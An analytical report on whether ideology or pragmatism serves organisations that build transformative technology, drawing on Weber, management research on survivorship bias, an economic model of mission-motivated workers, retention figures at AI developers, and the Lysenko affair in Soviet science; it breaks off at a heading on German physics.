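# Ideology and pragmatism in organisations that build transformative technology: historical cases and what they imply for AI developers

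## What counts as ideology, pragmatism and a better outcome

Some organisations that build powerful new technology exist to serve a cause, such as ending a disease or winning a war, and others exist to sell whatever customers will pay for. Most do both and argue internally about the balance. How to strike that balance is an old question, but companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have made it newly urgent, because several of them say they work for humanity as a whole while competing hard for customers and capital. In *Notes on Anthropic*, the journalist Rowland Manthorpe asked of two of these companies, "Does history favour pragmatism or ideology?" Answering this question requires defining both terms and what counts as a better outcome.

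Ideology here means a set of beliefs about what a technology is for, or about how the world works, that an organisation follows even when doing so loses money or is inconvenient. Pragmatism means choosing what works or sells at the time, and changing course when results or customer demand favour something else. Both terms are neutral here. *The Insidious Ambiguity of Ideology*, a philosophical essay, lists three specialised meanings of ideology: a rationalisation that serves someone's interests, pseudoscientific totalitarian zeal, and a political outlook. It argues that blending them has produced an untenable everyday sense in which all thinking is ideological, and proposes that ideological thinking is instead a vice anyone may fall into at times. This report keeps the idea that people think ideologically at times, but leaves open whether doing so is a vice, because the historical cases are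 needed to judge whether following a belief despite its disadvantages does harm.

Ideology and pragmatism are both matters of degree. In psychology, *The cognitive and perceptual correlates of ideological attitudes* treats dogmatism as a dimension that reflects how certain people are of their beliefs and how little they tolerate other beliefs, whatever those beliefs are. For an organisation, the natural measures are how much revenue, time or talent it has given up to keep to a belief, and how much contrary evidence it took to change its mind. A company whose beliefs have never conflicted with its income could be anywhere on the scale. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), expects the real test of such a company to come when public benefit "becomes costly".

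### Purpose, doctrine and legal form

An organisation's purpose is what it exists to achieve. Its doctrine is what its people believe about facts and methods. Its legal form determines who owns it, who elects the directors and what the directors must legally consider. People often infer one of these from another, but such inferences are unreliable.

Suppose a company exists to bring safe drinking water to poor villages. It is ideological about its purpose, because it turns away a bottling firm that offers double the price for its filters. It is pragmatic about method, because it uses ceramic, charcoal or chlorine depending on which killed the most germs per dollar in last month's tests. If the founder decided that only ceramic was natural and stopped reading the tests, the company's purpose would stay the same but the villagers would be worse off. An outsider could not learn any of this from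 the company's registration papers.

A mission-driven organisation, whatever its legal form, has a stated purpose other than profit and recruits and makes decisions according to that purpose. Manthorpe thinks doctrine sets Anthropic apart more than good intentions do. The company has definite beliefs about risk, the state, geopolitics and labour markets, while other companies have vaguely "good" values. His example is a paper Anthropic published during President Trump's visit to China, which argued that the United States should keep China from competing in AI. Manthorpe is sure this was ideological but does not know whether it was ethical.

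The histories of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic matter most here. All three are frontier AI developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models and grew out of DeepMind, a London start-up that Google bought in 2014. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and became a for-profit company in 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, which holds 26% of the company and controls the company's board through a special share, according to a critic's commentary, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report on the foundation's wealth. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which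 makes the Claude models, in 2021. Anthropic (2026) describes itself as "dedicated to securing [AI's] benefits and mitigating its risks". In November 2026 it sold shares to the public for the first time and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must legally balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain to Ortutay how they differ from ordinary companies. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth, so their duty to shareholders would have obliged them to sell even if they thought he was the wrong owner for a public forum. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation,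 the law could have required them to consider more than the price. But public benefit corporations have wide discretion over how to measure their public benefit, and few listed companies have adopted the form. Those that have, such as the glasses retailer Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than the AI developers.

Manthorpe thinks OpenAI and Anthropic differ despite their shared legal form. He calls OpenAI "a pragmatic organisation with a mission" and Anthropic "a mission that has had to build a company around itself", though he grants that each has some of both. This is tentative evidence, since it is one journalist's impression from company events and interviews.

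### Weber's two ethics

The best-known version of the contrast between conviction and practical judgement comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, in *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture published in 1919. Weber held that two maxims can guide ethical conduct. A person who follows an ethic of conviction (the standard English translation has "ultimate ends") does what is right and leaves the results to God or the world. A person who follows an ethic of responsibility has to answer for the foreseeable results, including those that come about through other people's ordinary failings. Weber's example of the ethic of conviction is a committed syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist. Proof that a planned action will strengthen reactionary forces and deepen the oppression of the workers makes no impression on the syndicalist, who will blame any bad results on the world or other people's stupidity.

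Weber's distinction between conviction and responsibility concerns what a person will accept as a reason, so it does not match the legal distinction between charities and businesses, which governs money and votes. A charity that drops a cherished programme because a trial showed no effect is acting on responsibility. A company whose founder refuses a profitable product on principle, whatever the consequences, is acting on conviction. Weber also warned that an ethic of conviction is not the same as irresponsibility, nor an ethic of responsibility the same as unprincipled opportunism. The responsible politician also serves a cause, and Weber thought that the mere "power politician", who has none, achieves nothing that lasts. A firm that sells whatever pays, without considering what its customers do with the product, therefore meets neither standard.

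Someone who follows either ethic may also be ideological in the sense defined above. Some developers think advanced AI is dangerous but build it anyway, so that less careful rivals do not get there first. They follow the ethic of responsibility because they argue from foreseeable results, but their argument rests on a doctrine about what the rivals will do. If the doctrine is wrong, they will make the wrong decision however carefully they weigh the consequences. Weber concluded that the two ethics supplement each other and that a person fit for politics needs both. He was speaking of politics, whose decisive means he took to be violence, and companies resemble states only up to a point, but his conclusion applies to them well enough.

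### Four tests of outcome

Weber also observed that the final result of political action regularly bears little relation to its original meaning. Judging an organisation by its intentions is therefore no use, and judging it by "success" is too vague. Four separate questions do better:

1. Did the technology work, and how soon?
2. What harm did it do, including to people who never chose to use it?
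3. Who benefited: customers, owners, one government, the public at large?
4. Did the founding purpose survive, or did the organisation undergo mission drift, a gradual movement away from that purpose, usually towards what funders or customers reward?

Different standards for a better outcome often give conflicting answers. The clearest case is the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb. It was a great success as engineering. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, point out that it went from a standstill in 1942 to two types of working weapon in three years, and that everybody on the project knew it had succeeded after the first test explosion. It did far worse when judged by harm, because the government used the bombs against civilian populations over the objections of many of the scientists, and an arms race followed that some of them had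 predicted in writing. Martin and Halina conclude that the project was a success only if success means producing a gadget. In other cases, such as the race to sequence the human genome, the dispute is mostly about who benefits.

There is no agreed way to weigh the four tests against each other, so anyone who thinks that conviction "worked" in a given case has to say which test they are using. Most of the management literature measures profits and share prices, which cover only a small part of the question about benefit.

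### Why famous cases mislead

Failed organisations close, leave few records and attract few biographers, so the histories people remember are mostly about survivors, and lessons drawn from them are prone to survivorship bias. Jerker Denrell described this problem for management research in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*. According to Krakovsky (2004), he got the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies, where the speaker praised their persistence and their ability to win over sceptics. Denrell reflected that these qualities are also necessary "in order to fail spectacularly", because a bad idea does most damage when somebody stubborn and persuasive is behind it. Risky strategies tend to end very well or very badly and cautious ones in the middle, so a study of winners alone will make risk look like a cause of success. The same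 may well be true of ideology. If conviction widens the spread of results without raising the average, believers will make up most of both the celebrated founders and the forgotten failures.

Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, show with a small diagram how far selection can distort the picture. Four of the five successes in a chosen set have some trait. Among all 17 successes only six have it, and in the whole population, failures included, the trait goes with failure. The arithmetic behind this is Bayes' theorem:

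P(success | trait) / P(success) = P(trait | success) / P(trait)

A trait makes success more likely only if it is more common among successful organisations than among all organisations. Finding out whether ideological organisations do better therefore requires counting how many failed organisations were ideological, which hardly anyone has done.

Knowing about the bias does not protect people from it. Lifchits and colleagues showed participants five start-ups that had each reached a billion-dollar valuation. One group saw the names of founders who had finished college, and another saw the same companies with the names of co-founders who had dropped out. The participants in the analysis had all acknowledged that the examples were one-sided. They then bet, for a one-dollar bonus, on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout was more likely to build such a company. Those who had seen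 dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on the dropout.

Hindsight also distorts judgements of motives and character. *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (Rosenzweig, 2007) describes the halo effect, the habit of inferring specific qualities from a general impression. In experiments by the psychologist Barry Staw, groups told they had performed well remembered themselves as more cohesive and more open to change than groups told they had performed badly, although their actual performance was about equal. This effect makes reports of a strong shared purpose in a successful company unreliable.

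*Built to Last* (1994), by Jim Collins and Jerry Porras, makes the most influential claim that ideology improves company performance. It compared 18 long-successful "visionary" companies with 18 good but less outstanding ones from the same industries, such as Boeing with McDonnell Douglas, and concluded that a strong core ideology was among the things that set the visionary companies apart. Rosenzweig objects that much of the evidence came from press articles and retrospective interviews, whose authors and subjects already knew which companies had succeeded. By his count, reported in CFO magazine, only eight of 17 visionary companies beat the stock market average in the five years after the study period. Profitability rose at five and fell at eleven.

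However, the actuary Mary Pat Campbell (2025) reports in *Business Classics Follow-Up* that all 18 companies still existed in 2014, at least in major part, while only nine of the comparison companies were still publicly traded. The halo effect cannot explain this result, because it came after the book, but the result is still only weak evidence that ideology was the cause. Collins and Porras had picked the 18 for their durability, and a company that leaves the stock market because another buys it has not necessarily failed.

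Leaders' own recollections need similar care. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, asked chief executives for their firms' current strategy, and two years later asked them to recall it. Of the later accounts, 58% disagreed with the earlier ones, in a pattern that suggested either poor memory or a wish to look good. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined the study and thought the problem less serious, provided that researchers use reliable measures. Even if they are right, a founder's account of motives from decades ago deserves less trust than a letter or minutes from the time. Statements made at the time can also be self-serving. Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not sell shares to the public that year because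 it wanted to put safety first. That may have been the real reason, but a company with quite different reasons for waiting could have said the same.

Even with a complete and honest record, confounding remains a problem, because organisations that differ in ideology usually differ in other things that affect the result. The builders of the atomic bomb had a strong sense of purpose because they feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. Martin and Halina list four other advantages. The basic physics was already done, the technical problem was well defined, refugees from Europe had brought an unusual concentration of talent to the United States, and the government spent $2 billion, about $30 billion in late-2010s dollars. Nobody can tell from this one case how much the sense of purpose contributed.

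Large samples help with part of this. Rosenzweig distinguishes noise, random errors that cancel out as cases accumulate, from bias, errors that all lean one way. A sample of a thousand companies reduces the effect of any one company's luck and lets researchers compare firms of similar size, age and funding. It doesn't correct the bias in a survey whose respondents all knew how the companies had performed. *Built to Last* drew on filing cabinets full of documents, but that much material doesn't remove bias either. A large sample deserves more weight when someone recorded the organisations' beliefs before the results were known and kept the failed organisations in the sample.

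A natural experiment addresses confounding more directly. In one, similar cases happen to be treated differently without a researcher arranging it, so their results can be compared. The Soviet Union comes close, because the same rulers in the same decades forced an official doctrine on geneticists and largely spared physicists. The weak point is always the reason for the different treatment, since it may also affect the results. If the rulers spared a science because it was already useful to them, its later success owes something to that usefulness as well as to the freedom. A single case cannot settle what caused an outcome, but it can show how a belief changed a particular decision, which a table of a thousand companies seldom does.

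## How a shared purpose affects recruitment and effort

A shared purpose affects results most directly through who takes the job and how hard they work. A chemist who cares about malaria may turn down a perfume company for a lower-paid job at a malaria laboratory, and may work harder there. An employer with an attractive mission would then get better work for lower pay. Economists have worked out when this should happen, and what the employer loses by changing the mission afterwards.

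### A model of motivated workers

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models an employer and a worker whose project either succeeds or fails. The worker chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of success. Effort reduces the worker's payoff by e²/2, so each extra bit is harder than the last. The employer can see whether the project succeeded but not how hard the worker tried, so pay can depend only on the outcome. Success gives the employer π, which may be money or satisfaction, and gives the worker a bonus b plus θ, the value the worker places on serving the mission. The employer also pays a fixed wage, but keeps it at subsistence level because it has no effect on effort. The figures below leave it out.

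The worker wants to make e(b + θ) − e²/2 as large as possible, and does so by choosing

e = b + θ

A worker who values the mission at 0.2 will therefore work as hard for a bonus of 0.1 as an indifferent colleague will for 0.3. The employer, knowing this, chooses the bonus that maximises (π − b)(b + θ). A larger bonus makes success likelier but leaves the employer less of each success. As long as the worker has no better offer elsewhere, the best compromise is

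b = (π − θ)/2, or zero if θ exceeds π

Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer. The first two rows of the table compare a worker who doesn't care about the mission with one who does. In the last two rows, the leaders have changed the mission to one the committed worker values at only 0.1.

| Situation | θ | Bonus b | Effort e | Employer's expected gain | Worker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
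| Worker indifferent to the mission | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| Worker committed to the mission | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Mission changed, bonus as before | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| Mission changed, bonus revised | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.123 | 0.061 |

The employer pays a committed worker a third of the bonus it would pay an indifferent one and gets two-thirds more effort, and both sides are better off. The change of mission undoes most of this gain. Effort first falls to 0.2, less than an indifferent worker would supply, because the bonus is still at the low level that suited the old mission. Increasing the bonus to 0.25 raises effort to 0.35, still well short of the original 0.5.

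Rival employers make the change costlier. Under the old mission, an outside offer worth 0.1 to the worker would have made no difference, since the job was worth 0.125. After the change the job is worth 0.061, and the worker will leave unless the bonus rises to about 0.35. When the employer has to match an outside offer worth u, effort equals √(2u) and the bonus equals √(2u) − θ. The mission then has no effect on effort and benefits the employer only by reducing the bonus it has to pay.

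Besley and Ghatak also show that when employers compete for staff, workers end up with employers who share their mission, because a well-matched pair always gains more in total than a mismatched one. An employer can move the mission closer to what the staff want instead of paying them more, and in their example the best choice is halfway between what each side wants. But recruits who expect the employer to abandon the mission later have little reason to accept lower pay for it. Besley and Ghatak think this is one reason to have a board of trustees that protects the mission.

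Their main warning is that matching people on mission can "entrench bureaucratic conservatism and resistance to innovations". This is because, with the best bonus in place, the employer's expected gain is (π + θ)²/4, so a change is worth making only if it raises the sum of π and θ. Suppose a new product line would raise π from 0.6 to 0.8. A company with indifferent staff would adopt it. But if the staff care about the mission and the change would cut their θ from 0.4 to 0.1, the sum would fall from 1.0 to 0.9 and the employer would do better to refuse. Whether refusing is good depends on whether the product line betrays the purpose or serves it better in a way the staff dislike, and the model treats the two cases alike. It also measures only a project's chance of success, and Besley and Ghatak acknowledge that some missions, including ideological ones, may do society no good.

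The paper illustrates its model with real cases. For-profit hospitals tie more of their managers' pay to performance than nonprofit hospitals do, as the model predicts. In Britain, Margaret Thatcher's government tried to change the mission of the public services in the 1980s, and according to the paper, motivation fell. Unemployment was high, so few staff had better offers and pay schemes changed little. When jobs became plentiful in the 1990s, the government began to consider private-sector incentives. This reading is plausible, but the model was developed after the events and other explanations are possible.

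### Laboratory tests

Gerhards (2013), in *Incentives for Motivated Agents*, tested the model on 42 full-time employees of the German branch of an international humanitarian organisation. In an online task, each employee picked an effort level from 1 to 15 and earned a piece rate of 1, 5 or 10 points per unit, less a cost that rose with the square of effort, as in the model. Anyone who cared only about money would have picked an effort level equal to the piece rate. Each unit of effort also produced a donation, which went either to an aid project of the employee's choice or to a local theatre.

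The employees chose more effort for the aid project than for the theatre at every rate of pay. At the lowest rate, their effort averaged 6.6 for the aid project and 5.0 for the theatre, at the middle rate 8.7 and 7.5, and at the highest 11.5 and 11.1. The mission therefore made the most difference when pay was low. In the model, the effects of bonus and mission add together, so the gap should have been the same at every rate. Gerhards suggests that high pay crowded out some of the employees' own motivation.

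The employers, played by students, departed further from the theory, which predicted that they would pay less when the worker had a mission to care about. They paid more. Those who most supported the humanitarian organisation chose the highest rates, which Gerhards attributes to a wish to help its work. An employer who shares the mission may not want to save money on workers' pay.

When Gerhards repeated the experiment with 72 students as the workers, the gaps were almost the same, so the effect wasn't limited to career aid workers. In *Pro-social missions and worker motivation* (Fehrler and Kosfeld, 2014), by contrast, subjects who could choose the mission of their job worked no harder than a control group. In a second experiment, subjects could choose whether to take a job with their preferred mission. About a third took it even when it cost them money, and these people did work harder,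 according to Gerhards's summary. Gerhards thinks the first experiment may have missed an effect because the same pairs dealt with each other for ten rounds, which gave workers other reasons to try hard.

Both studies found extra effort among people with some attachment to the cause, but their results conflict for everyone else. If Fehrler and Kosfeld are right, an organisation gains more from attracting believers than from promoting its mission to existing staff. The stakes in both studies were only a few euros, and in Gerhards's experiment "effort" was a number that people picked on a screen, so the results are weak evidence about whether people will work long hours for ten years.

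### Start-ups built on commitment

According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts*, James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton tracked 167 young high-tech companies in Silicon Valley, starting in 1994, for the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies. They sorted the companies by the founders' ideas about what would keep employees, how to coordinate their work and whom to hire, and found five employment models.

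Companies on the commitment model hired people who fitted the culture, and relied on loyalty and the example of colleagues. Star companies hired the most talented people they could get and gave them interesting work and a lot of freedom. Engineering companies hired for specific skills and relied on interesting work and peer pressure. Bureaucratic companies managed through formal rules, and autocratic ones through pay and close oversight.

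Baron and Hannan found that the commitment companies were the least likely to fail and the quickest to go public. After going public, however, the star companies grew fastest in market value.

Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) reported that changing the employment model during a company's first decade harmed its success and growth in market value more than replacing the founding chief executive with an outsider. A new chief executive temporarily slowed share price growth but, without a change of employment model, did not significantly raise the risk of failure. Besley and Ghatak's theory would predict harm from changing the employment model, since employees who joined on one set of terms find themselves working on another. But companies in trouble are also more likely to reorganise, so some of the damage may have come before the change.

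The project has an advantage over most business histories because the researchers followed young companies forward and kept the failures in the sample. It is less directly relevant to ideology, since the commitment model concerns attachment to a company and its people, and employees can be very loyal to a firm that makes an ordinary product such as network switches. The results support hiring for shared values and then keeping commitments to the people hired, but they don't show that those values have to include a cause.

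### Purpose and profit in large companies

Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim (2019), in *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance*, measured purpose more directly, using 456,666 survey responses from employees of 429 listed US companies between 2006 and 2011. Employees rated four statements from one to five, including "My work has special meaning: this is not just a job", and the researchers averaged the ratings. Surveying employees avoids relying on corporate websites, where any company can claim to have a purpose.

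On its own, purpose had no clear relation to financial performance. Companies whose staff felt a stronger sense of purpose did not earn higher returns on their assets. Investors also did not value these companies more highly relative to their assets, after an adjustment for how content employees were in general. The adjustment used employees' answers to an unrelated statement, that their workplace was physically safe, to guard against the halo effect.

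The sample may explain the null result. All the companies had applied for a place on *Fortune* magazine's list of the best companies to work for, and their average purpose score was 4.3 out of 5. Gartenberg and colleagues recognise that, with so few low-scoring companies to compare, a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

They then looked at which other answers accompanied purpose, and found two patterns. In some companies a sense of purpose came with camaraderie: people had fun and felt like a family. These companies performed no better than others. In the rest it came with clarity: managers had a clear view of where the organisation was going, made their expectations plain and supplied the resources for the job. Moving from the bottom tenth to the top tenth on this combination was associated with a return on assets 3.8 percentage points higher, against an average of about 10%.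 A portfolio of the high scorers' shares would have beaten the return expected for its risk by 6.9% a year.

The link between sense of purpose and performance came from the beliefs of middle managers and salaried professionals. Senior executives reported the strongest sense of purpose, but their answers had no relation to performance. This is some evidence against the idea that success makes everyone feel purposeful, because executives and sales staff would be the first to know of the company's success and would benefit most from it. It is also a reason to give less weight to leaders' claims about how inspired their organisation is.

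The study still does not claim cause and effect, since nothing in its data changed a company's purpose alone. The company-wide link with return on assets disappeared after controlling for the previous year's return, although the link with market value remained. Good management may well produce clarity, purpose and profit together. The contrast between clarity and camaraderie is still useful, because a shared purpose that gave people no guidance in their daily work seems to have had little financial value.

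### Hiring and retention at AI companies

Frontier AI developers compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom could work almost anywhere. In the model, when workers have outside offers this good, the mission's only effect is to let an employer pay less than its rivals.

Anthropic's early record is consistent with that. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of 650 million professionals, put Anthropic's retention rate at 80%, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the rate was the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Meanwhile,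 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was refusing to match the very high salaries offered by Meta and others.

Anthropic's lead over DeepMind in retention was only two percentage points, and SignalFire's researchers thought some of the movement was natural because Anthropic was the fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff. The salary figures also exclude shares. People who turned down cash from Meta to hold stock in a fast-growing private company may have been making a financial bet, whether or not they believed in the mission.

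More recent figures show a wider gap. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis of 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies by the British firm Zeki Data. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

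These ratios depend on how fast a company hires as well as on how loyal its staff are. If two companies of 100 people each lose ten in a year, and one hires 20 while the other hires 220, their ratios are 2 and 22 although their staff are equally likely to leave. Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year since 2022, and DeepMind's by 27%, so much of the difference between their ratios reflects growth. Fast growth affects retention rates too. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. If that is right, most of the present staff joined too recently to count in a two-year retention rate, and the 80% figure describes Anthropic when it was much smaller.

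DeepMind's case is closer to the change of mission in the worked example. It had attracted academics with open-ended science and the freedom to publish. It then reorganised around Google's Gemini models, tightened its internal review of papers and held back some strategically sensitive ones for six months. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Thirteen of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's protein-structure system, have left.

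A fall in θ would produce departures like these, but so would several other things that happened in the same years. Current and former staff also mentioned cash offers from rivals, low morale, frustration at Google's position in the race, and the appeal of shares in companies about to list. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 21% went to Meta, which was recruiting with large cash offers. If disappointment with a changed mission were the main cause, it would be odd for Meta to attract almost as many of them as Anthropic.

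Correlations between mission and retention also cannot show whether a mission changes people or only selects them. Anthropic's staff might stay because the work means more to them, or because the company picked people who seldom change jobs. The difference matters for growth. In Fehrler and Kosfeld's experiment, only about a third of the subjects would give up money for a mission. If researchers are similar, a company can fill its first few hundred posts with people motivated by its mission more easily than its next few thousand. SignalFire (2026) found that the mix of jobs at the leading AI laboratories was becoming more like that of large technology companies, especially in sales, marketing and design. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 should make its retention figures more informative, because employees who were staying only for their shares will be able to sell them and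 leave.

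## What happens when doctrine decides technical questions

A belief that attracts good staff can still ruin their work if an organisation uses it to settle questions that experiments should settle. Soviet science under Joseph Stalin is the closest thing to a natural experiment. At a meeting in August 1948, the Soviet state suppressed genetics, the study of how traits are inherited, in favour of a home-grown doctrine. Within months officials were preparing a similar meeting for physics, but they called it off in 1949, while Soviet physicists were building an atomic bomb. Nazi Germany is a useful comparison because its government drove out many physicists while a separate campaign attacked modern physics itself, which helps distinguish some of the effects of losing people from those of imposing a doctrine.

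### How Lysenko's doctrine took over Soviet biology

Soviet genetics was strong in the 1920s. When the British geneticist William Bateson visited in 1925, his former student Nikolai Vavilov was running 400 research stations with around 20,000 workers, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, rose by promising faster results. His best-known technique, vernalisation, chilled the seeds of winter crops so that farmers could sow them in spring. He claimed that it greatly increased yields and that the plants passed the change on to their offspring.

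Other scientists took vernalisation seriously at first. Vavilov praised it at the International Genetics Congress of 1932 because controlling when plants flowered let breeders cross varieties from different parts of the world (deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, 2017, *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1*). Officials, however, wanted more grain and had little interest in a laboratory method. Several leading plant scientists advised thorough testing before farms adopted the technique, but the government ordered its immediate use in 1931 (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019, *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*). By 1935 the technique had proved laborious and sometimes harmful, because the treated seeds germinated less well, and Lysenko blamed enemies for these problems.

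Holloway (2019), in *Science, Technology, and Modernity*, attributes Lysenko's appeal to the state of the countryside. Stalin had forced the peasants onto collective farms, and millions had died in the famine that followed. Geneticists could offer hybrid varieties, but these required deliveries of fresh seed to chaotic farms every year. Lysenko's methods needed no deliveries, implied no criticism of collective farming, and received very little monitoring. The idea that organisms inherit acquired characteristics also suited the party's ideology.

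Terror removed many of Lysenko's opponents. The state shot 12 of the agricultural academy's 52 members between 1936 and 1938. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943. Even so, schools and universities kept teaching genetics, and biologists kept criticising Lysenko, until 1948.

That summer the academy held a week-long session. Lysenko kept the preparations secret, and most of his critics did not attend (Kojevnikov, 1996, *President of Stalin's Academy*). Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. Stalin had edited Lysenko's speech in advance, and his notes show that he did not accept every part of the doctrine. Beside a claim that all science is class-based he wrote, "Ha ha! And what about mathematics?" (Baxter, 2009, *We can always shoot them later*, a review of an archival history). At the end of the session Lysenko announced that the party's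 Central Committee had approved his report. Three of the eight defenders of genetics recanted immediately, and four more did so later.

Historians disagree about how close Lysenko came to losing. Kojevnikov thinks that geneticists, with help from party officials, had nearly won the argument in the spring of 1948, until Lysenko complained to Stalin. Borinskaya and colleagues think that Stalin's support made Lysenko's victory certain, and they cite a letter of October 1947 in which Stalin told Lysenko that the future belonged to Lysenko's side. The letter is good evidence of Stalin's opinion, but the party officials who criticised Lysenko months later evidently did not know that Stalin had already sided with him.

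The doctrine did its damage largely through decisions about who held academic posts. On 23 August the minister of higher education ordered the dismissal of everyone who had actively fought Lysenko's biology. Universities dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, including 66 professors. Borinskaya and colleagues quote an estimate that several thousand people in all lost their jobs, rank or leadership positions. Isai Prezent, Lysenko's chief ideologist, took over the biology faculty at Moscow State University. The authorities also withdrew and destroyed textbooks, and laboratories lost the mutant strains they needed for research.

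Silencing the critics also let other poor work go unchallenged. Kojevnikov explains that the session followed the rules of a party congress, under which the losing side had to dissolve and nobody could reopen the debate. In 1950, official scientific sessions praised Olga Lepeshinskaia, who said she had seen cells emerge from unstructured living matter, and Gevork Bosh'ian, who said viruses turned into bacteria and back again.

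Genetics fully returned to Soviet education only after Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor and Lysenko's second protector, fell from power in 1964. The damage to teaching lasted longer, because Lysenko's followers still ran agricultural colleges and trained new supporters. The man who had chaired the 1948 session was president of the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978.

The damage to harvests is much harder to establish. Lysenko promised Stalin 15,000 kilograms of wheat per hectare at a time when ordinary yields were 700 to 800, and never came close. But collectivisation and drought would have reduced harvests even without him, and the famine of 1932–33 came before he dominated agricultural science. Some good breeding continued. Pavel Luk'ianenko developed high-yielding semi-dwarf wheat while Lysenko was in power, which deJong-Lambert and Krementsov take as evidence that the campaign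 against genetics was less complete than historians once thought. Luk'ianenko publicly credited Lysenko's biology while relying on what he had learned from Vavilov.

### The physics meeting that never took place

Preparations for a meeting on physics began in November 1948. According to Kojevnikov, who worked from party and academy archives, an organising committee held 41 long sessions over three months, booked a hall for 600 participants and drafted a resolution. Physicists at Moscow University resented the Academy of Sciences' control of journals and money, and used the committee to accuse leading academicians of philosophical idealism and of grovelling to the West. Most of their main targets were Jewish. The meeting did not open on 21 March 1949 as planned.

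Physicists have long told a story about why the meeting was cancelled. In the version Kowalski posted online, Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the bomb project, suggested purging quantum mechanics and relativity. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, replied that the bomb's design depended on both theories. Beria told Stalin, who had the meeting cancelled. Kowalski was quoting the physicist E. Kruglyakov, who had heard the story from Kurchatov's deputy. In another version, Stalin said to leave the physicists in peace because "We can always shoot them later." Baxter repeats this version as an allegation.

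No known document confirms any of this. Kojevnikov doubts the story, partly because Kurchatov had not yet produced a bomb and had little influence, and partly because nobody could safely argue that correct philosophy would harm correct physics. Records show that the party's Secretariat made the decision on 9 April, when it approved a note from the head of propaganda, Dmitry Shepilov, that called the meeting badly prepared and proposed postponing it without naming a new date. Kojevnikov suspects quiet manoeuvring by Sergei Vavilov, the Academy's president and Nikolai's brother. Holloway finds the Beria story plausible but agrees that no document supports it.

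The broader claim that the bomb protected physicists is better supported. In 1952 leading nuclear scientists wrote to Beria that an article attacking quantum mechanics would harm the teaching of physics and so interfere with the atomic project. Vizgin (1999), in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, argues that physicists used this argument repeatedly in the 1940s and 1950s and that it saved their field from the fate of biology. Even in the hostile committee of 1949, critics left people on the bomb project alone.

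However, genetics and physics may not have faced the same danger, which weakens the natural experiment. Kojevnikov found that nobody on the committee accused quantum mechanics itself of idealism, and he thinks the meeting would have changed who ran Soviet physics but would not have banned any theory. Baxter gives a harsher account, in which university physicists attacked the academicians for adopting quantum mechanics and relativity at all.

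Linguistics complicates the comparison further. In 1950 Stalin joined a public debate about language and brought down Nikolai Marr's anti-Western school in favour of conventional comparative linguistics. Linguistics had no weapons project to protect it, but the same sort of political intervention that wrecked genetics favoured the sounder theory here because Stalin happened to prefer it. Holloway observes that Stalin claimed the authority to decide scientific questions but had no reliable way to know whether he was right.

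### German Physics and the dismissals of 1933

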